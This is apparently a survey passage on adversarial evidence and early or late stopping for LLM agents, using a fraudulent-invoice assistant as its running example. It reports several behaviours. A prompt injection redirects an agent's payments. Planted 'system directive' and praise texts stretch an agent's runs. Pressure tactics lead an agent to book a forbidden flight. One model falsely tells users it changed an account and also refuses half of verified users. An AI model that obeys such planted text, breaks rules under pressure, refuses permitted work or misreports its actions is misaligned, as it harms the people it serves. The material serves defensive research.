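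The decision maker must keep the chance of error below a level *α* against every permitted alteration. Within that constraint, they try to stop early, while the opponent tries to delay them. The score for each hypothesis is log(1/*α*) divided by the expected number of observations, and the total score is a sum of these with fixed weights. A pair of strategies is a *Nash equilibrium* if neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy. Pan and colleagues prove that their pair is a Nash equilibrium in the limit as *α* goes to zero. At any particular *α*, one side might still gain a little by changing strategy.

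At equilibrium, the decision maker compares the record so far with everything the opponent could have produced under each hypothesis, and accepts a hypothesis once the record is too far from anything the opponent could have produced under a rival hypothesis. The required distance shrinks roughly as log(1/*α*)/*n* as the record length *n* grows. The opponent's best reply is to make the true hypothesis look as much as possible like its nearest rival.

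In a numerical example from the paper, an event has probability 0.38 under one hypothesis and 0.5 under the other, and the opponent can shift each probability by 0.025. The best attack moves them towards each other, to 0.405 and 0.475. The divergence falls from about 0.029 to about 0.01, so a reliable decision takes nearly three times as many observations. If the opponent could shift each probability by 0.06, it could move both to 0.44. The event would then be equally likely under both hypotheses, and no number of observations could distinguish them.

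Pan and colleagues rule this out by assuming that Δ is small enough that the altered distributions still differ. Without that assumption, a decision maker who insists on certainty never stops waiting, and one with a cap on observations has to guess on reaching it. The stopping rule determines which failure occurs, but no rule avoids both.

The paper also considers an opponent who does not know which hypothesis is true and must apply the same alteration under every hypothesis. The decision maker then does at least as well as before. This helps little in the invoice case, because a fraudster knows the request is false, and a saboteur who wants the supplier to go unpaid may well know it is genuine.

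Allowing more than two hypotheses brings the theory closer to real requests, which can have several readings. But the theorem assumes that the list of readings is fixed before the first observation, so it does not cover an opponent who can keep adding to the list. When the opponent plants a notice that suggests a new reading, the equilibrium rule would require evidence against that reading too before accepting any other.

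### An opponent who sees the results in advance

*Mismatched Binary Hypothesis Testing* (Boroumand and Guillén i Fàbregas, 2021) considers an opponent who sees every future result before deciding which ones to change. The tester runs Wald's ordinary test on the altered results. The opponent can make any changes that keep the proportions of each result in the altered record within a distance *r* of the true proportions after every observation.

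The paper describes an upper bound on the average stopping time and gives a lower bound on the error exponents, *E*₀ and *E*₁. For small *r*, their product satisfies

*E*₀*E*₁ ≥ (D(*P*₁‖*P*₀) − 2√(*rθ*₀)) × (D(*P*₀‖*P*₁) − 2√(*rθ*₁)),

apart from terms that vanish faster than √*r*. *P*₀ and *P*₁ are the honest distributions. If *r* is measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, *θ*₀ and *θ*₁ are twice the variance of the log-likelihood ratio under *P*₁ and *P*₀. Without tampering, each bracket is just the divergence between the two distributions.

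Because the loss grows with the square root of *r*, a little tampering can do a lot of harm. In the invoice case, *r* = 0.01 lets the opponent reduce the share of results that favour the truth from 80% to about 74%. In natural logarithms, each bracket falls from 0.83 to about 0.52, a loss of more than a third. Both values are guaranteed minimums, so the actual loss may be smaller. The lead itself grows by about 0.48 per check instead of 0.6, so a decision that requires a large lead takes about a quarter longer.

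This opponent is less dangerous than their foresight suggests, because the restriction is tightest at the start. With *r* = 0.01, changing even one of the first 14 results would move the proportions too far, so an assistant that normally pays after about five checks would never see an altered result. A real fraudster, however, usually forges the first message the assistant reads. The theorem is better suited to slow corruption of a long record, such as a log or a database that an agent consults hundreds of times.

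### Five sources, one of them corrupt

An attacker who has taken over one mailbox can send anything from it, starting with the first message, but has no influence over the bank. *Game Theoretical Approach to Sequential Hypothesis Test with Byzantine Sensors* (Li, Mo and Hao, 2019) studies an opponent with this kind of limit, who knows the truth, completely controls *c* of *s* sources, and can send anything from them. The designer knows how many sources are corrupt but not which.

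In their voting rule, each source has its own running sum and votes for a hypothesis when the sum reaches a threshold. The decision maker acts when *r* sources have voted the same way. The paper requires *r* to be more than half of *s*.

Suppose the invoice assistant has five sources: the owner, the supplier's telephone number on file, the bank, the purchase ledger and the shared folder. An attacker controls one of them. If all five must agree, the attacker can prevent any decision by keeping that source silent. If one vote is enough, the attacker can forge it and the assistant pays at once. If three votes are required, a forged vote succeeds only if two honest sources also support it by mistake, and a silent source causes a stall only if two of the four honest sources also fail to support the truth.

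Suppose, for example, that each honest source votes at most once, independently of the others, and is right 85% of the time, wrong 5%, and never answers in the remaining 10%. The attacker chooses whichever behaviour serves their aim.

| Votes required | Honest mistakes needed for a wrong decision | Chance of a wrong decision | Honest failures needed for a stall | Chance of a stall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
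| 1 | 0 | 100% if the forged vote comes first | 4 | 0.01% |
| 3 | 2 | 1.4% | 2 | 11% |
| 4 | 3 | 0.05% | 1 | 48% |
| 5 | 4 | under 0.001% | 0 | 100% |

Li and colleagues recommend *r* = *s* − *c* votes, which is four when one of five sources is corrupt. They prove that this is an equilibrium strategy with a performance of (*s* − 2*c*)*I*, where *I* is the performance of a single honest source. In the five-source example, that is 3*I*. Each corrupt source lowers performance by 2*I* because the opponent can use it to cancel an honest one. The opponent's best attack makes one source always appear to support the first hypothesis and another always appear to support the second, whatever the truth, which leaves three informative sources.

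For three votes, the same proof guarantees only 2*I*. For five votes it guarantees nothing, because it bounds the wait for *r* votes under attack by the wait for *r* + *c* votes without an attack, and five sources cannot supply six votes. A single vote is outside the range the paper allows.

In the paper, four votes work better than three because the honest sources always answer. Each one keeps observing, even after a mistaken vote, until its sum eventually reaches the correct threshold. As the thresholds rise, the extra wait for the slowest honest source becomes negligible compared with the total wait. An assistant can't count on an answer when its supplier may not pick up the phone. In the table, going from three votes to four reduces the chance of a wrong payment by more than one percentage point but raises the chance of a stall from 11% to 48%. The better choice depends on how much harm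 each failure would do.

Requiring three votes also works with two corrupt sources, though the guarantee falls to *I*. If four votes were required, two corrupt sources could stall the decision permanently by staying silent. If the designer knows only an upper limit on the number of corrupt sources, Li and colleagues subtract that limit from *s* to get the required number of votes. Preparing for two corrupt sources when there is only one lowers the guarantee from 3*I* to 2*I*.

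### Deadlines that the other party can make true

The deadline in the invoice case was false, and a call to the supplier would have exposed it, but a seller can also set a real deadline. *Search Deterrence* (Armstrong and Zhou, 2016) studies sellers who want to keep customers from discovering rival offers. A customer who looks elsewhere before buying would normally be free to come back, so the seller makes coming back harder or more expensive. An *exploding offer* expires if the customer leaves, a *buy-now discount* applies only on the first visit, and a deposit makes the customer pay to keep the offer open.

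A small example shows the mechanism. Suppose an offer is worth 10 to the buyer after paying the price. Looking elsewhere costs 2 and is equally likely to turn up an offer worth 16 or nothing at all. If the buyer can return, searching is worth

0.5 × 16 + 0.5 × 10 − 2 = 11,

so the buyer searches. If the offer explodes, searching is worth only 0.5 × 16 − 2 = 6, and the buyer accepts at once. A discount of a little over 1 for buying immediately would also be enough, because it would make buying now worth more than the 11 from searching. The seller has told no lies, and has changed neither the cost of searching nor what the buyer might find. Searching has become less attractive because the buyer loses the fallback.

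Armstrong and Zhou find that deterring search is profitable for an individual seller under mild conditions, although sellers can be worse off when they all do it. They also find that a seller who cannot commit to a price for returning customers has reason to charge them more, because their return suggests they found nothing better. In many cases the outcome is an exploding offer, and no customers return after searching.

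An agent that shops or negotiates for someone therefore cannot protect itself just by verifying deadlines, because a deadline can be real, as it is in this example. Once the seller has made the offer, accepting is the right choice. But the buyer would do better if the seller knew in advance that the buyer always searches. The seller would then have no reason to set a deadline, because an exploding offer would always lose the sale, while an ordinary offer would succeed half the time. Always searching works only against sellers who know about the policy and respond to it. Against other sellers, it leaves the buyer 4 worse off on average, with 6 instead of 10.

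### Honest evidence that stops at a convenient moment

Controlling when evidence collection stops can be as useful as controlling what the evidence shows. In *Research and the Approval Process* (2019), Henry and Ottaviani analyse an informer who pays for research, such as a drug company running trials, and an evaluator who decides whether to approve. The informer gains from approval whether or not the drug works, while the evaluator wants to approve only if it does. Both see the results as they arrive, so the informer cannot falsify or hide them. The benchmark is Wald's solution for a single decision maker who considers both parties' interests.

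An informer who decides when research ends has no reason to continue once the evaluator is just willing to approve. In the invoice example, suppose a wrong payment costs four units and a wrong refusal costs one. The assistant is then willing to pay once it is 80% sure, which takes a lead of one. The sender supplies honest results, each right 80% of the time, and stops as soon as the lead reaches one.

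A genuine request always reaches the assistant's threshold for payment eventually. A fraudulent one reaches it with probability 0.25 if the sender can continue indefinitely at no cost. If half of all requests are genuine, 80% of those the assistant pays are genuine, so its confidence is accurate. Yet the evidence has not reduced its average loss, which is 0.5 whether it refuses every request or pays all the genuine ones and a quarter of the fraudulent ones.

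An assistant that insisted on a lead of three would pay only one fraudulent request in 64, and its average loss would fall to about 0.03. But genuine senders would have to supply five results on average instead of fewer than two. In Henry and Ottaviani's model, each result costs the informer money, so a demanding standard can lead the informer to abandon a good project. They find that, among the ways they compare of dividing authority between the parties, giving it to the informer is best for the two combined when research is expensive enough. That conclusion counts the informer's profit as a benefit, so it does not apply when the sender is a fraudster, whose gains the agent's principal has no reason to value.

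### What carries over to language-model agents

The papers on altered evidence assume that the tester knows how honest evidence behaves, but an LLM agent has no reliable figure for how often an email about bank details is true. Boroumand and Guillén i Fàbregas analyse what happens when Wald's test uses the wrong distributions. If the evidence still favours the true hypothesis on average, the test works, but its stopping time and error rate differ from what the designer intended. Adjusting the thresholds could restore the best trade-off, but choosing them requires the true distributions, which the designer does not know.

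If the evidence points the wrong way on average, the chance of error approaches one as the thresholds rise. Suppose planted documents make the assistant's checks only 45% reliable. If the assistant requires a lead of 3 before deciding, it is wrong 65% of the time, and if it requires a lead of 10, it is wrong 88% of the time. Raising the confidence threshold makes this assistant more likely to pay the fraudster, even though it looks like the cautious response.

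Assuming a limit on the number of corrupt sources is reasonable for sensors, because someone has to install each one, but not for documents, because an attacker who can write to the shared folder can add as many as they like. The limit makes sense only for channels that are separately hard to take over, such as the owner's authenticated account or a telephone number recorded before the request arrived. The whole folder therefore counts as one source, however many documents it contains.

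Honest sources can also share a mistake, just as several documents can derive from one forged letter. If the purchase ledger and the clerk who answers the supplier's telephone make the same mistake 5% of the time, the chance of a wrong decision under the three-vote rule rises from 1.4% to at least 5%. False warnings with a shared origin can also stall the decision.

The counting argument behind the voting rule still holds, because it uses no probabilities. If *c* of the *s* channels are corrupt and the rule requires *r* votes, a wrong decision needs *r* − *c* honest channels to fail, and a stall needs more than *s* − *c* − *r* honest channels to withhold their support. A designer can work out both numbers for a proposed rule before knowing how reliable any channel is. The calculation shows that requiring unanimity lets any single channel block a payment.

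The limit on what any rule can learn also still holds. If an attacker can make a genuine request and a fraudulent one produce the same evidence, neither a statistical test nor a language model can tell them apart by reading more. An assistant then needs a channel that the attacker cannot write to, or a safe default for when no such channel responds.

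## Experiments that push an agent to act early

According to the theory, an agent that believes a false deadline makes fewer checks and more mistakes. To test this on a language model, an experimenter would change only how urgent a task appears and count the checks the agent makes before it commits. Six studies from 2025 and 2026 come close to this experiment. Two of them vary only urgency, but they mainly measure how much the model writes or whether it accepts an offer.

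### Urgent wording and shorter reasoning

The simplest way to hurry a model is to tell it that the user has no time. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World*, asked six open-weight models 2,017 questions, with and without such a sentence. They ran each test five times and counted *tokens*, the words and word fragments that a model writes. The questions came from the standard sets OpenBookQA (common sense and elementary science), GSM8K (school mathematics) and GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science).

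On average across the six models, the urgent sentence shortened answers by 10.6% on OpenBookQA, 8.4% on GSM8K and 5.5% on GPQA-Diamond. The table gives the figures for one model on all three sets and for two others where the effect was larger.

| Model | Question set | Tokens, normal | Tokens, urgent | Change | Accuracy, normal | Accuracy, urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | OpenBookQA | 289 | 259 | −10.4% | 96.6% | 96.4% |
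| Llama-3.3-70B | GSM8K | 242 | 226 | −6.5% | 93.2% | 93.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | GPQA-Diamond | 808 | 754 | −6.7% | 49.0% | 49.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | OpenBookQA | 206 | 164 | −20.7% | 96.4% | 96.2% |
| QwQ-32B | GSM8K | 759 | 655 | −13.7% | 96.2% | 96.6% |

On the two easier sets, no model's accuracy moved by a full percentage point. On GPQA-Diamond, all six models scored slightly higher when hurried, by 0.2 to 4.1 points. Wang and colleagues suggest that urgency may steer models away from unnecessary exploratory reasoning. That explanation fits the largest gain poorly, because the model that improved by 4.1 points shortened its answers by less than 1%. GPQA-Diamond also has only 198 questions, so a gain of 4.1 points is about eight questions.

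These models lost almost no accuracy when they wrote less, but each question already contained all the evidence they would get, so hurrying could only shorten their reasoning. The evidence that would expose a fraudulent invoice is outside the prompt. An agent has to call the supplier to get it, and no amount of reasoning replaces the call. This result is therefore weak evidence that an agent would stay accurate if it made fewer checks.

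It is also unclear whether the models were responding to time pressure. As the paper points out, "quick" and "brief" are close in meaning, so a model may treat a plea for speed as a request for a short answer. If so, the same plea might shorten an agent's report to its owner without affecting how many checks the agent makes.

A second experiment in the paper makes the outcome depend on time. An agent searches an 8×8 grid for a hidden bomb, guided by signals that give its distance and direction. The agent has 300 seconds, and each token of its reasoning uses up a fixed amount of that time. In a version with a treasure and no clock, the models wrote about the same amount at each step. With the countdown, Llama-3.3-70B and QwQ-32B wrote less as time ran out, while Qwen2.5-72B, which was brief from the start, hardly changed. In a harder version, the bomb moves, and the agent has to use a move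 each time it checks the bomb's current location. The invoice assistant faces the same choice between checking and acting. However, the main results for this version again cover the length of the reasoning, not how often the agents chose to check.

### Deadlines in a negotiation

*Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar, 2026) studied a decision closer to a payment, because accepting an offer ends the negotiation. Two copies of a model bargained over a job, one as the hiring manager and one as the candidate. They had to settle seven issues, including salary, start date and location, and each had a private table showing how many points every option was worth. Either could walk away and take an alternative worth 4,500 points. The negotiation lasted 240, 300 or 360 seconds, and each message used as much time as it would take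 to speak aloud.

The experimenters varied what the agents heard about the clock:

- in the control condition, they learned the total time once, at the start;
- in the countdown condition, every turn also began with the number of seconds left;
- in the urgency condition, every turn began with a short reminder that the deadline was approaching and that they should hurry, without any figure.

The main tests used GPT-5.1-chat-latest, which powered ChatGPT at the time, with 100 negotiations for each condition and time limit. The agents reached a deal in 4% of negotiations (12 of 300) in the control condition and 32% (97 of 300) with the countdown. The urgency reminder produced more deals than the countdown, and the difference was statistically significant at 360 seconds and across all three time limits combined.

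The model negotiated well when the experimenters limited the number of turns instead of the seconds, closing 98% to 100% of deals. But when they told it the time limit only once, it tended to hold out until time ran out. Acting sooner was usually right here, so the reminder corrected a fault.

The most important result for an attacker is that a phrase with no information about time worked better than an accurate clock. An ideal assistant would use the time remaining to calculate how much it would lose by waiting, and a vague reminder would give it no new information after the first turn. The reminder also appeared before the other side's message, in a position that a real counterparty controls. But the agents already knew from their instructions that they had a deadline. The experiment does not show whether the phrase would work on an agent with no deadline, or on one that could check whether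 the deadline was real.

It is harder to tell whether hurry made the deals worse. Sehgal and colleagues compare payoffs only for the control and countdown conditions. The combined value of the final offer to both sides was almost the same, 19,476 points without the countdown and 19,454 with it. But one side can get a worse deal without changing the combined value, because its loss is the other side's gain.

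Their analysis of individual offers is more informative. Among offers worth the same to the recipient under the same time limit, the countdown multiplied the odds of acceptance by 6.38. An extra 1,000 points for the recipient multiplied the odds by 2.01. The countdown therefore had the same effect on acceptance as an extra

1,000 × ln 6.38 / ln 2.01 ≈ 2,650 points,

in a game where the candidate could earn at most 19,200. If a false countdown worked as well as a true one, a counterparty could use it to offer considerably less and still get a yes. Countdown negotiations did not end in fewer turns. They averaged 7.3 messages against 6.7 in the control condition, because the messages were shorter. The agents lowered the standard an offer had to meet, and a count of turns alone would have missed it.

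The effect varied widely between models. The countdown raised the deal closure rate in most of the ten configurations tested, but significantly in only five. GPT-4.1's rate rose from 44.7% to 72.0%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 closed almost no deals under any condition. The small model Qwen3-8B, with its reasoning switched off, still closed about 31% of deals under the countdown, but the combined value of its final offers fell from 9,108 points to 6,457.

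Repeating the original time limit at every turn helped much less than the countdown, which suggests that the agents had not simply forgotten it. Telling them to estimate the elapsed time before each move raised GPT-5.1-chat-latest from 1.7% to 35.7% but lowered GPT-5-mini from 16.3% to 14.3%. All these models date from 2025, and the results are too uneven to predict how a newer model will respond to a given form of time pressure without testing it.

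### Taking the first offer without being hurried

An agent may stop early out of habit. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulates a market in which assistant agents buy meals or building work for customers, and service agents sell for competing businesses. An assistant searches for businesses, writes to some, receives proposals and pays for one. The customer benefits only if the purchase includes everything requested, and benefits more when the price is lower.

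Bansal and colleagues tested how assistants chose between proposals. The first to arrive won 60% to 100% of the time, and the third rarely won. They estimate that answering first gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage, larger than any other competitive factor they measured. The effect was weakest when GPT-4.1 hired contractors, where it chose the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13.3%, a ratio of 4.5. In some conditions, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the first proposal every time.

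Nobody had attacked these assistants or told them to hurry. The paper describes the result as an advantage of speed over quality, but selection rates alone do not show that the customers lost anything. A companion test, which varied the order of search results, used three identical businesses. If the proposals in this test were also equally good, an assistant that took the first one saved time without leaving its customer worse off.

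Another experiment suggests that the habit can hurt customers. When the search returned 100 businesses instead of three, the total benefit to customers fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, by 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting, and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models wrote to only a small fraction of the businesses on the longer list. Gemini-2.5-Flash wrote to all of them but did no better. The researchers suspect that a longer list brings in early proposals from unsuitable businesses, which the assistants accept.

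An attacker who knows about this habit doesn't need a false deadline. Suppose the invoice assistant asks three suppliers for a quotation and takes the first offer. A dishonest supplier can get the order by replying within a second, because its software does not check stock or calculate a fair price. Verifying deadlines would not help, because the message contains none. Like the short-sighted assistant in the theory, this one already stops so early that a false deadline would change nothing.

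Bansal and colleagues also tested manipulation by having a business plant misleading text in its own description. The tactics were false credentials, invented popularity, scare stories about competitors, a basic prompt injection and a stronger one written as an emergency notice. GPT-4o and two smaller open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, were vulnerable to several of these, and the injections often redirected all their payments to the manipulator. GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5-Flash mostly resisted, although the emergency notice had some effect on Gemini. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost completely.

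None of the tactics used a countdown or claimed that stock was running out. The emergency notice comes closest to creating time pressure, but it also accuses named competitors of crimes and health violations, so its effect cannot be attributed to alarm alone. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the hardest model to manipulate but also one of the quickest to accept the first proposal. A developer who tested it only for resistance to manipulation would have missed how little it compared proposals.

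### Pressure from the prompt and pressure from the task

In the experiments so far, the urgency reached the agent as text. A task can also become urgent while the agent is working on it, as time, money or working tools run out. Jiang and Tang (2026), in *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*, call this "agentic pressure", which builds as the permitted ways of finishing the task disappear. In one of their examples, an agent has too few steps left to run every required check, so it must either fail the task or skip a check.

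A preliminary experiment put agents under pressure without using urgent wording. Agents planned trips under a set of rules, and the researchers either lengthened the task from its usual 10–20 steps to more than 50 or made the tools return occasional errors. In both cases, the agents followed a smaller share of the rules. Compliance fell more for the user's explicit requirements than for common-sense rules.

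The main experiment put the agent's goal in conflict with its rules. In one task, a traveller had to reach Tokyo by 09:00, but the rules forbade flying. The agent searched for trains, but the fastest arrived five hours late. Sometimes no permitted plan existed, and the right response was to refuse and explain why. The researchers measured adherence as the average share of applicable constraints the agent satisfied at each step. They counted a goal as achieved even if the agent broke a rule to reach it.

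| Model | Adherence, low pressure | Adherence, high pressure | Goals achieved, low pressure | Goals achieved, high pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.711 | 0.545 | 0.609 | 0.690 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.692 | 0.468 | 0.663 | 0.585 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.431 | 0.397 | 0.481 | 0.500 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.458 | 0.328 | 0.122 | 0.116 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.426 | 0.322 | 0.131 | 0.092 |

Every model followed fewer constraints under high pressure. Jiang and Tang argue that capable agents knowingly trade safety for success, and GPT-4o fits this account, because it achieved more goals while breaking more rules. Gemini 2.5 Pro fits it less well, because its adherence fell furthest but it also achieved fewer goals. In the Tokyo example, the agent acknowledged the ban, cited the urgency and booked a flight as an exception. Without the urgent wording, it met the same dead end and refused. This directly compares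 behavior with and without urgency, but the paper presents it as a case study, so it doesn't report how often urgency changes the outcome.

The experiment doesn't separate the two kinds of pressure as cleanly as the definition does. The researchers acknowledge that they created pressure through text, including urgency cues, rather than real consequences. The high-pressure tasks were also harder to complete within the rules, which could lower adherence even if urgency had no effect. The researchers then shielded the planning part of the agent from failed attempts and urgent messages, the signals they held responsible for the decline. The fall in adherence shrank from 0.224 to 0.125 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only from 0.166 to 0.146 for GPT-4o. Asking GPT-4o to criticise its own plan before acting did not help, and its adherence fell by 0.180.

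The distinction is still useful for thinking about attacks, because an agent can dismiss a false deadline once it discovers the lie, but a nearly exhausted step budget is a real limit. An attacker might be able to use up most of the assistant's steps by planting contradictions, and then send the fraudulent request. The assistant would then have a true reason to skip the call to the supplier. This combination of clarification flooding and forced premature commitment is an inference from the two mechanisms, and Jiang and Tang did not test it.

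### Urgency among other tactics

*TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026) simulates a customer who tries to talk a retail company's agent into something its written policy forbids. The customer cannot see the policy and changes tactics when the agent resists. Depending on the scenario, the tactics include urgency, claims of authority, a supposed earlier approval and threats to involve a manager. Some of the forbidden actions skip a required check, such as sending a refund as a new gift card to an outside email address without pre-approval.

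Averaged over six models, the failure rate was 17.53% higher with these attacks than with four earlier attack methods. It rose by a further 17.01% when the customer first completed an unrelated, legitimate request in the same conversation. These figures combine all the tactics, so the effect of urgency can't be separated out. Comparing the benchmark's polite and commanding versions of each task doesn't isolate urgency either, because the commanding versions are also blunter.

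Hashemi Rad and colleagues' definition of failure also makes stopping times harder to study, because it combines acting too early with not acting at all. An agent fails if it performs a forbidden action or if the company's database does not end in the correct state. In many tasks, the customer eventually asks for something the policy allows, and an agent that has become so suspicious that it refuses this request fails just like one that gave in. This score is sensible for a company that wants its agent to be both safe and useful, but an attack that made some models act too early and others fail to act would look like a single effect.

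### Better judgement or more reluctance

Signal detection theory, a branch of statistics about yes-or-no decisions under uncertainty, can separate these two errors. Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026) used it in *Correction or Manipulation?* to study how language models respond to users who disagree with them. They first found one group of questions that a model consistently answered correctly and another that it consistently answered wrongly. A simulated user then argued for a different answer, which was wrong in the first group and right in the second. A model with good judgement would change its answer only in the second group.

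Let *H* be the share of conversations in which the model gives way to a user who is right, and *F* the share in which it gives way to a user who is wrong. The function z turns a share into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations, so that z(0.5) = 0, z(0.84) ≈ 1 and z(0.16) ≈ −1. The two measures are

*d′* = z(*H*) − z(*F*)

*c* = −½ [z(*H*) + z(*F*)]

*Sensitivity*, *d′*, measures how much more readily the model gives way to users who are right than to users who are wrong. The *criterion*, *c*, measures its general reluctance to give way, and is negative when the model gives way easily and positive when it resists.

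Suppose a developer wants an agent to stop giving way to users who are wrong, and tries two changes.

| Agent | Gives way when the user is right | Gives way when the user is wrong | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 84% | 50% | 1.0 | −0.5 |
| After change A | 50% | 16% | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| After change B | 84% | 16% | 2.0 | 0 |

Both changes cut wrong concessions from 50% to 16%. Change A did this only by making the agent stubborn, and it now rejects half of all valid corrections. Change B improved the agent's judgement. The rate of wrong concessions alone does not distinguish the two changes, and an agent that ignored every user would get a perfect score on it.

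Basta and colleagues tested seven models. GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6 Luna Pro had a *d′* between 1.5 and 1.8 and gave way to a wrong user in at most 25% of conversations. DeepSeek-V3.2 and three sizes of Ministral had a *d′* below 0.9 and a negative criterion throughout. Llama 3.3 70B gave way in 96% to 100% of conversations whether the user was right or wrong, and these rates are too close to the maximum for a reliable estimate. When the user only asked Llama to double-check, it changed a correct answer 4% of the time, so the disagreement caused most of the changes.

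Stronger wording did little to make models more likely to concede. Four people rated how much pressure each message exerted, and higher-rated messages made concession significantly more likely only for Ministral 14B. They made the two GPT-6 models less likely to concede, roughly halving the odds for each additional point on the scale. In conversations where the pressure increased turn by turn, models were nearly always most likely to concede at the first challenge.

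Citing a textbook that the model could not consult had more effect. It lowered the criterion for five of the seven models compared with plain disagreement, and reduced *d′* for four. Attackers may therefore achieve more by planting a document that cites an unavailable source than by writing forcefully.

In the experiments by Basta and colleagues, users disagreed, claimed authority, said that others agreed, repeated themselves or cited a source, but none said that time was short. The finding about stronger wording does not apply to deadlines, because a deadline, unlike a more forceful assertion, gives the agent a new reason to decide sooner.

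### A required check that most models did not skip

In a second experiment, the models worked as customer-support agents that could change the email address on an account. The policy allowed the change only if a system line showed that the user had passed verification. Five of the seven models never made the change, or claimed to have made it, in 960 conversations each without valid verification. These five also acted on at least 98% of verified requests. Some of them, Llama most of all, had readily given up correct answers in the first experiment, so how easily a model changes its answer is a poor guide to whether it will break a rule.

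If the conversations were independent, zero failures in 960 would put the true rate below about 0.3%. But they used only thirty scenarios built from one template, so the result is weaker evidence than 960 independent conversations would be. The check was also easy to respect, because the system line told the agents the result and the simulated user's tactics did not include forging it. By contrast, an invoice assistant has to decide for itself whether to call the supplier, and it may have to judge whether the person who answers is genuine.

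The other two models failed in different ways. Ministral 3B changed the address without valid verification in 58 of 672 conversations. In 45 of these the user had claimed authority, a tactic that succeeded 36% of the time. Ministral 8B made only 12 unauthorised changes in 960 conversations, but that low rate is misleading on its own because the model also refused about half of the verified users. It told another 20% of them that it had made a change when it had not.

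In the question-answering experiment only, the researchers also tested an instruction they call *evidence-gated revision*. It tells the model to treat a user's claim as a reason to re-check its answer, and to change the answer only for an argument or fact that holds up. With this instruction, Llama gave in to wrong users who claimed authority 11% of the time, down from 97%. It also accepted corrections from users who were right only 38% of the time, down from 99%.

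The instruction shifted GPT-6 Luna's criterion, making it more reluctant to concede under every type of pressure, but did not improve its *d′*, which fell by 0.37 under plain disagreement. Ministral 3B's concession rates barely changed. Only Llama's *d′* improved, and part of that gain is probably because it started out conceding to almost everyone. Llama's *d′* was higher than with a simple warning not to agree too readily only when the user cited a source. An instruction like this could protect an invoice assistant from a fraudster but also make it ignore its owner's corrections.

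Sensitivity (*d′*) and criterion could also be used to test the effect of hurry, with genuine and fraudulent payment requests in place of users who are right and wrong. In the theory, the assistant that required a lead of three paid 98.5% of genuine requests and 1.5% of fraudulent ones, a *d′* of about 4.3. Under the false deadline it paid 80% and 20%, and *d′* fell to about 1.7. The criterion was zero both times, so losing checks lowered only sensitivity. A message that exaggerates the harm of refusing shifts the criterion instead, because the assistant then pays more requests of both kinds.

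### Who counted the checks

The six studies differ in whether they isolate urgency and in what they count.

| Study | Varies urgency alone | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Yes | Tokens written, correct answers |
| Sehgal and colleagues | Yes | Deals closed, offers accepted, value of offers, messages |
| Bansal and colleagues | No | Businesses contacted, proposal chosen, customer benefit |
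| Jiang and Tang | No, combined with conflicting rules | Constraints satisfied, goals achieved |
| Hashemi Rad and colleagues | No, one tactic among several | Forbidden actions, final state of the database |
| Basta and colleagues | Does not test it | Concessions, account changes without verification |

Bansal and colleagues came closest to counting checks by measuring how many businesses an assistant contacted before paying, but they did not pressure it to hurry. For each conversation, the support-agent experiment and *TACT-Bench* can show only whether an agent acted without a required check. The other studies record the final error or the length of the reasoning. None of the six isolates the effect of a false countdown or a claim of scarcity on a web-browsing agent.

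Urgent wording can change how much some models write and how readily they accept an offer. These studies don't show whether a false deadline makes an agent skip the tool call that would have exposed a fraud, or how many other checks it would skip. An experiment could test this by giving an agent a mixture of genuine and fraudulent invoices, along with tools to check them, and putting a false deadline on a random half of the invoices. The log would show how many checks the agent made before each payment, and the payments would give *d′* and *c*.

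## Experiments that keep an agent checking or asking

Researchers who study the opposite attack, which keeps an agent working or asking when it should stop, usually do count the agent's steps, replies to the user or tokens with and without the attack. Under attack, agents typically take a few times as many steps as normal, and some write hundreds of times as many tokens. But the attackers control very different things, from a paragraph on a web page to the model's weights, so a result for one attacker may not apply to another.

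### Text that makes finished work look unfinished

Xu and colleagues tested termination poisoning on eight models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini-3-Pro. They took 60 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of questions that an agent answers by browsing the web, handling files and calculating. For each task they prepared one planted text for each of ten strategies, and they ran every combination five times, for a total of 3,000 runs per model.

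The main measure is the *step amplification factor*, *T′*/*T*, the number of steps the agent takes under attack divided by the number it takes without an attack. The ten strategies belong to four families, and the last column of the table averages the published figures for the strategies in each family.

| Family | What the planted text does | Step amplification |
|---|---|---|
| Moved targets | Claims that the work covers only part of the subject, adds further stages, or describes the work as nearly complete | 2.35 |
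| Authority and effort | Poses as a system directive, points to the effort already spent, or cites what experts usually do | 2.45 |
| Circular requirements | Demands a check of every check, or makes each part of the answer depend on another part | 2.06 |
| Praise and scores | Praises the progress so far and encourages more, or awards an invented score that leaves room for improvement | 2.48 |

Averaged across all strategies and models, the attacks multiplied the number of steps by 2.33, so a task that normally takes six steps would take about 14. Praise was the most effective strategy, at 2.71. Praise gives the agent no reason to think its answer is wrong, so an ideal assistant would ignore it. In the negotiation experiment, a reminder to hurry likewise changed what agents did, although it contained almost no new information.

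Circular requirements, which make each part of the answer depend on another, had the weakest effect, even though no amount of work can satisfy them. They did not lengthen GLM-5's runs, and they shortened Kimi-K2-Thinking's to 0.89 of their normal length. Perhaps some models detect that a demand is impossible and drop it, but follow a request for a little more work because it seems reasonable.

Xu and colleagues contradict themselves about which models are most and least resistant. Their summary of the results names GPT-4o as the most vulnerable and Gemini-3-Pro as the most resistant. Their table of results by strategy shows GPT-4o-mini as the most vulnerable, with an average of 3.50, and GLM-5 as the most resistant, with 1.31. The table is more reliable because its averages match the individual figures in it.

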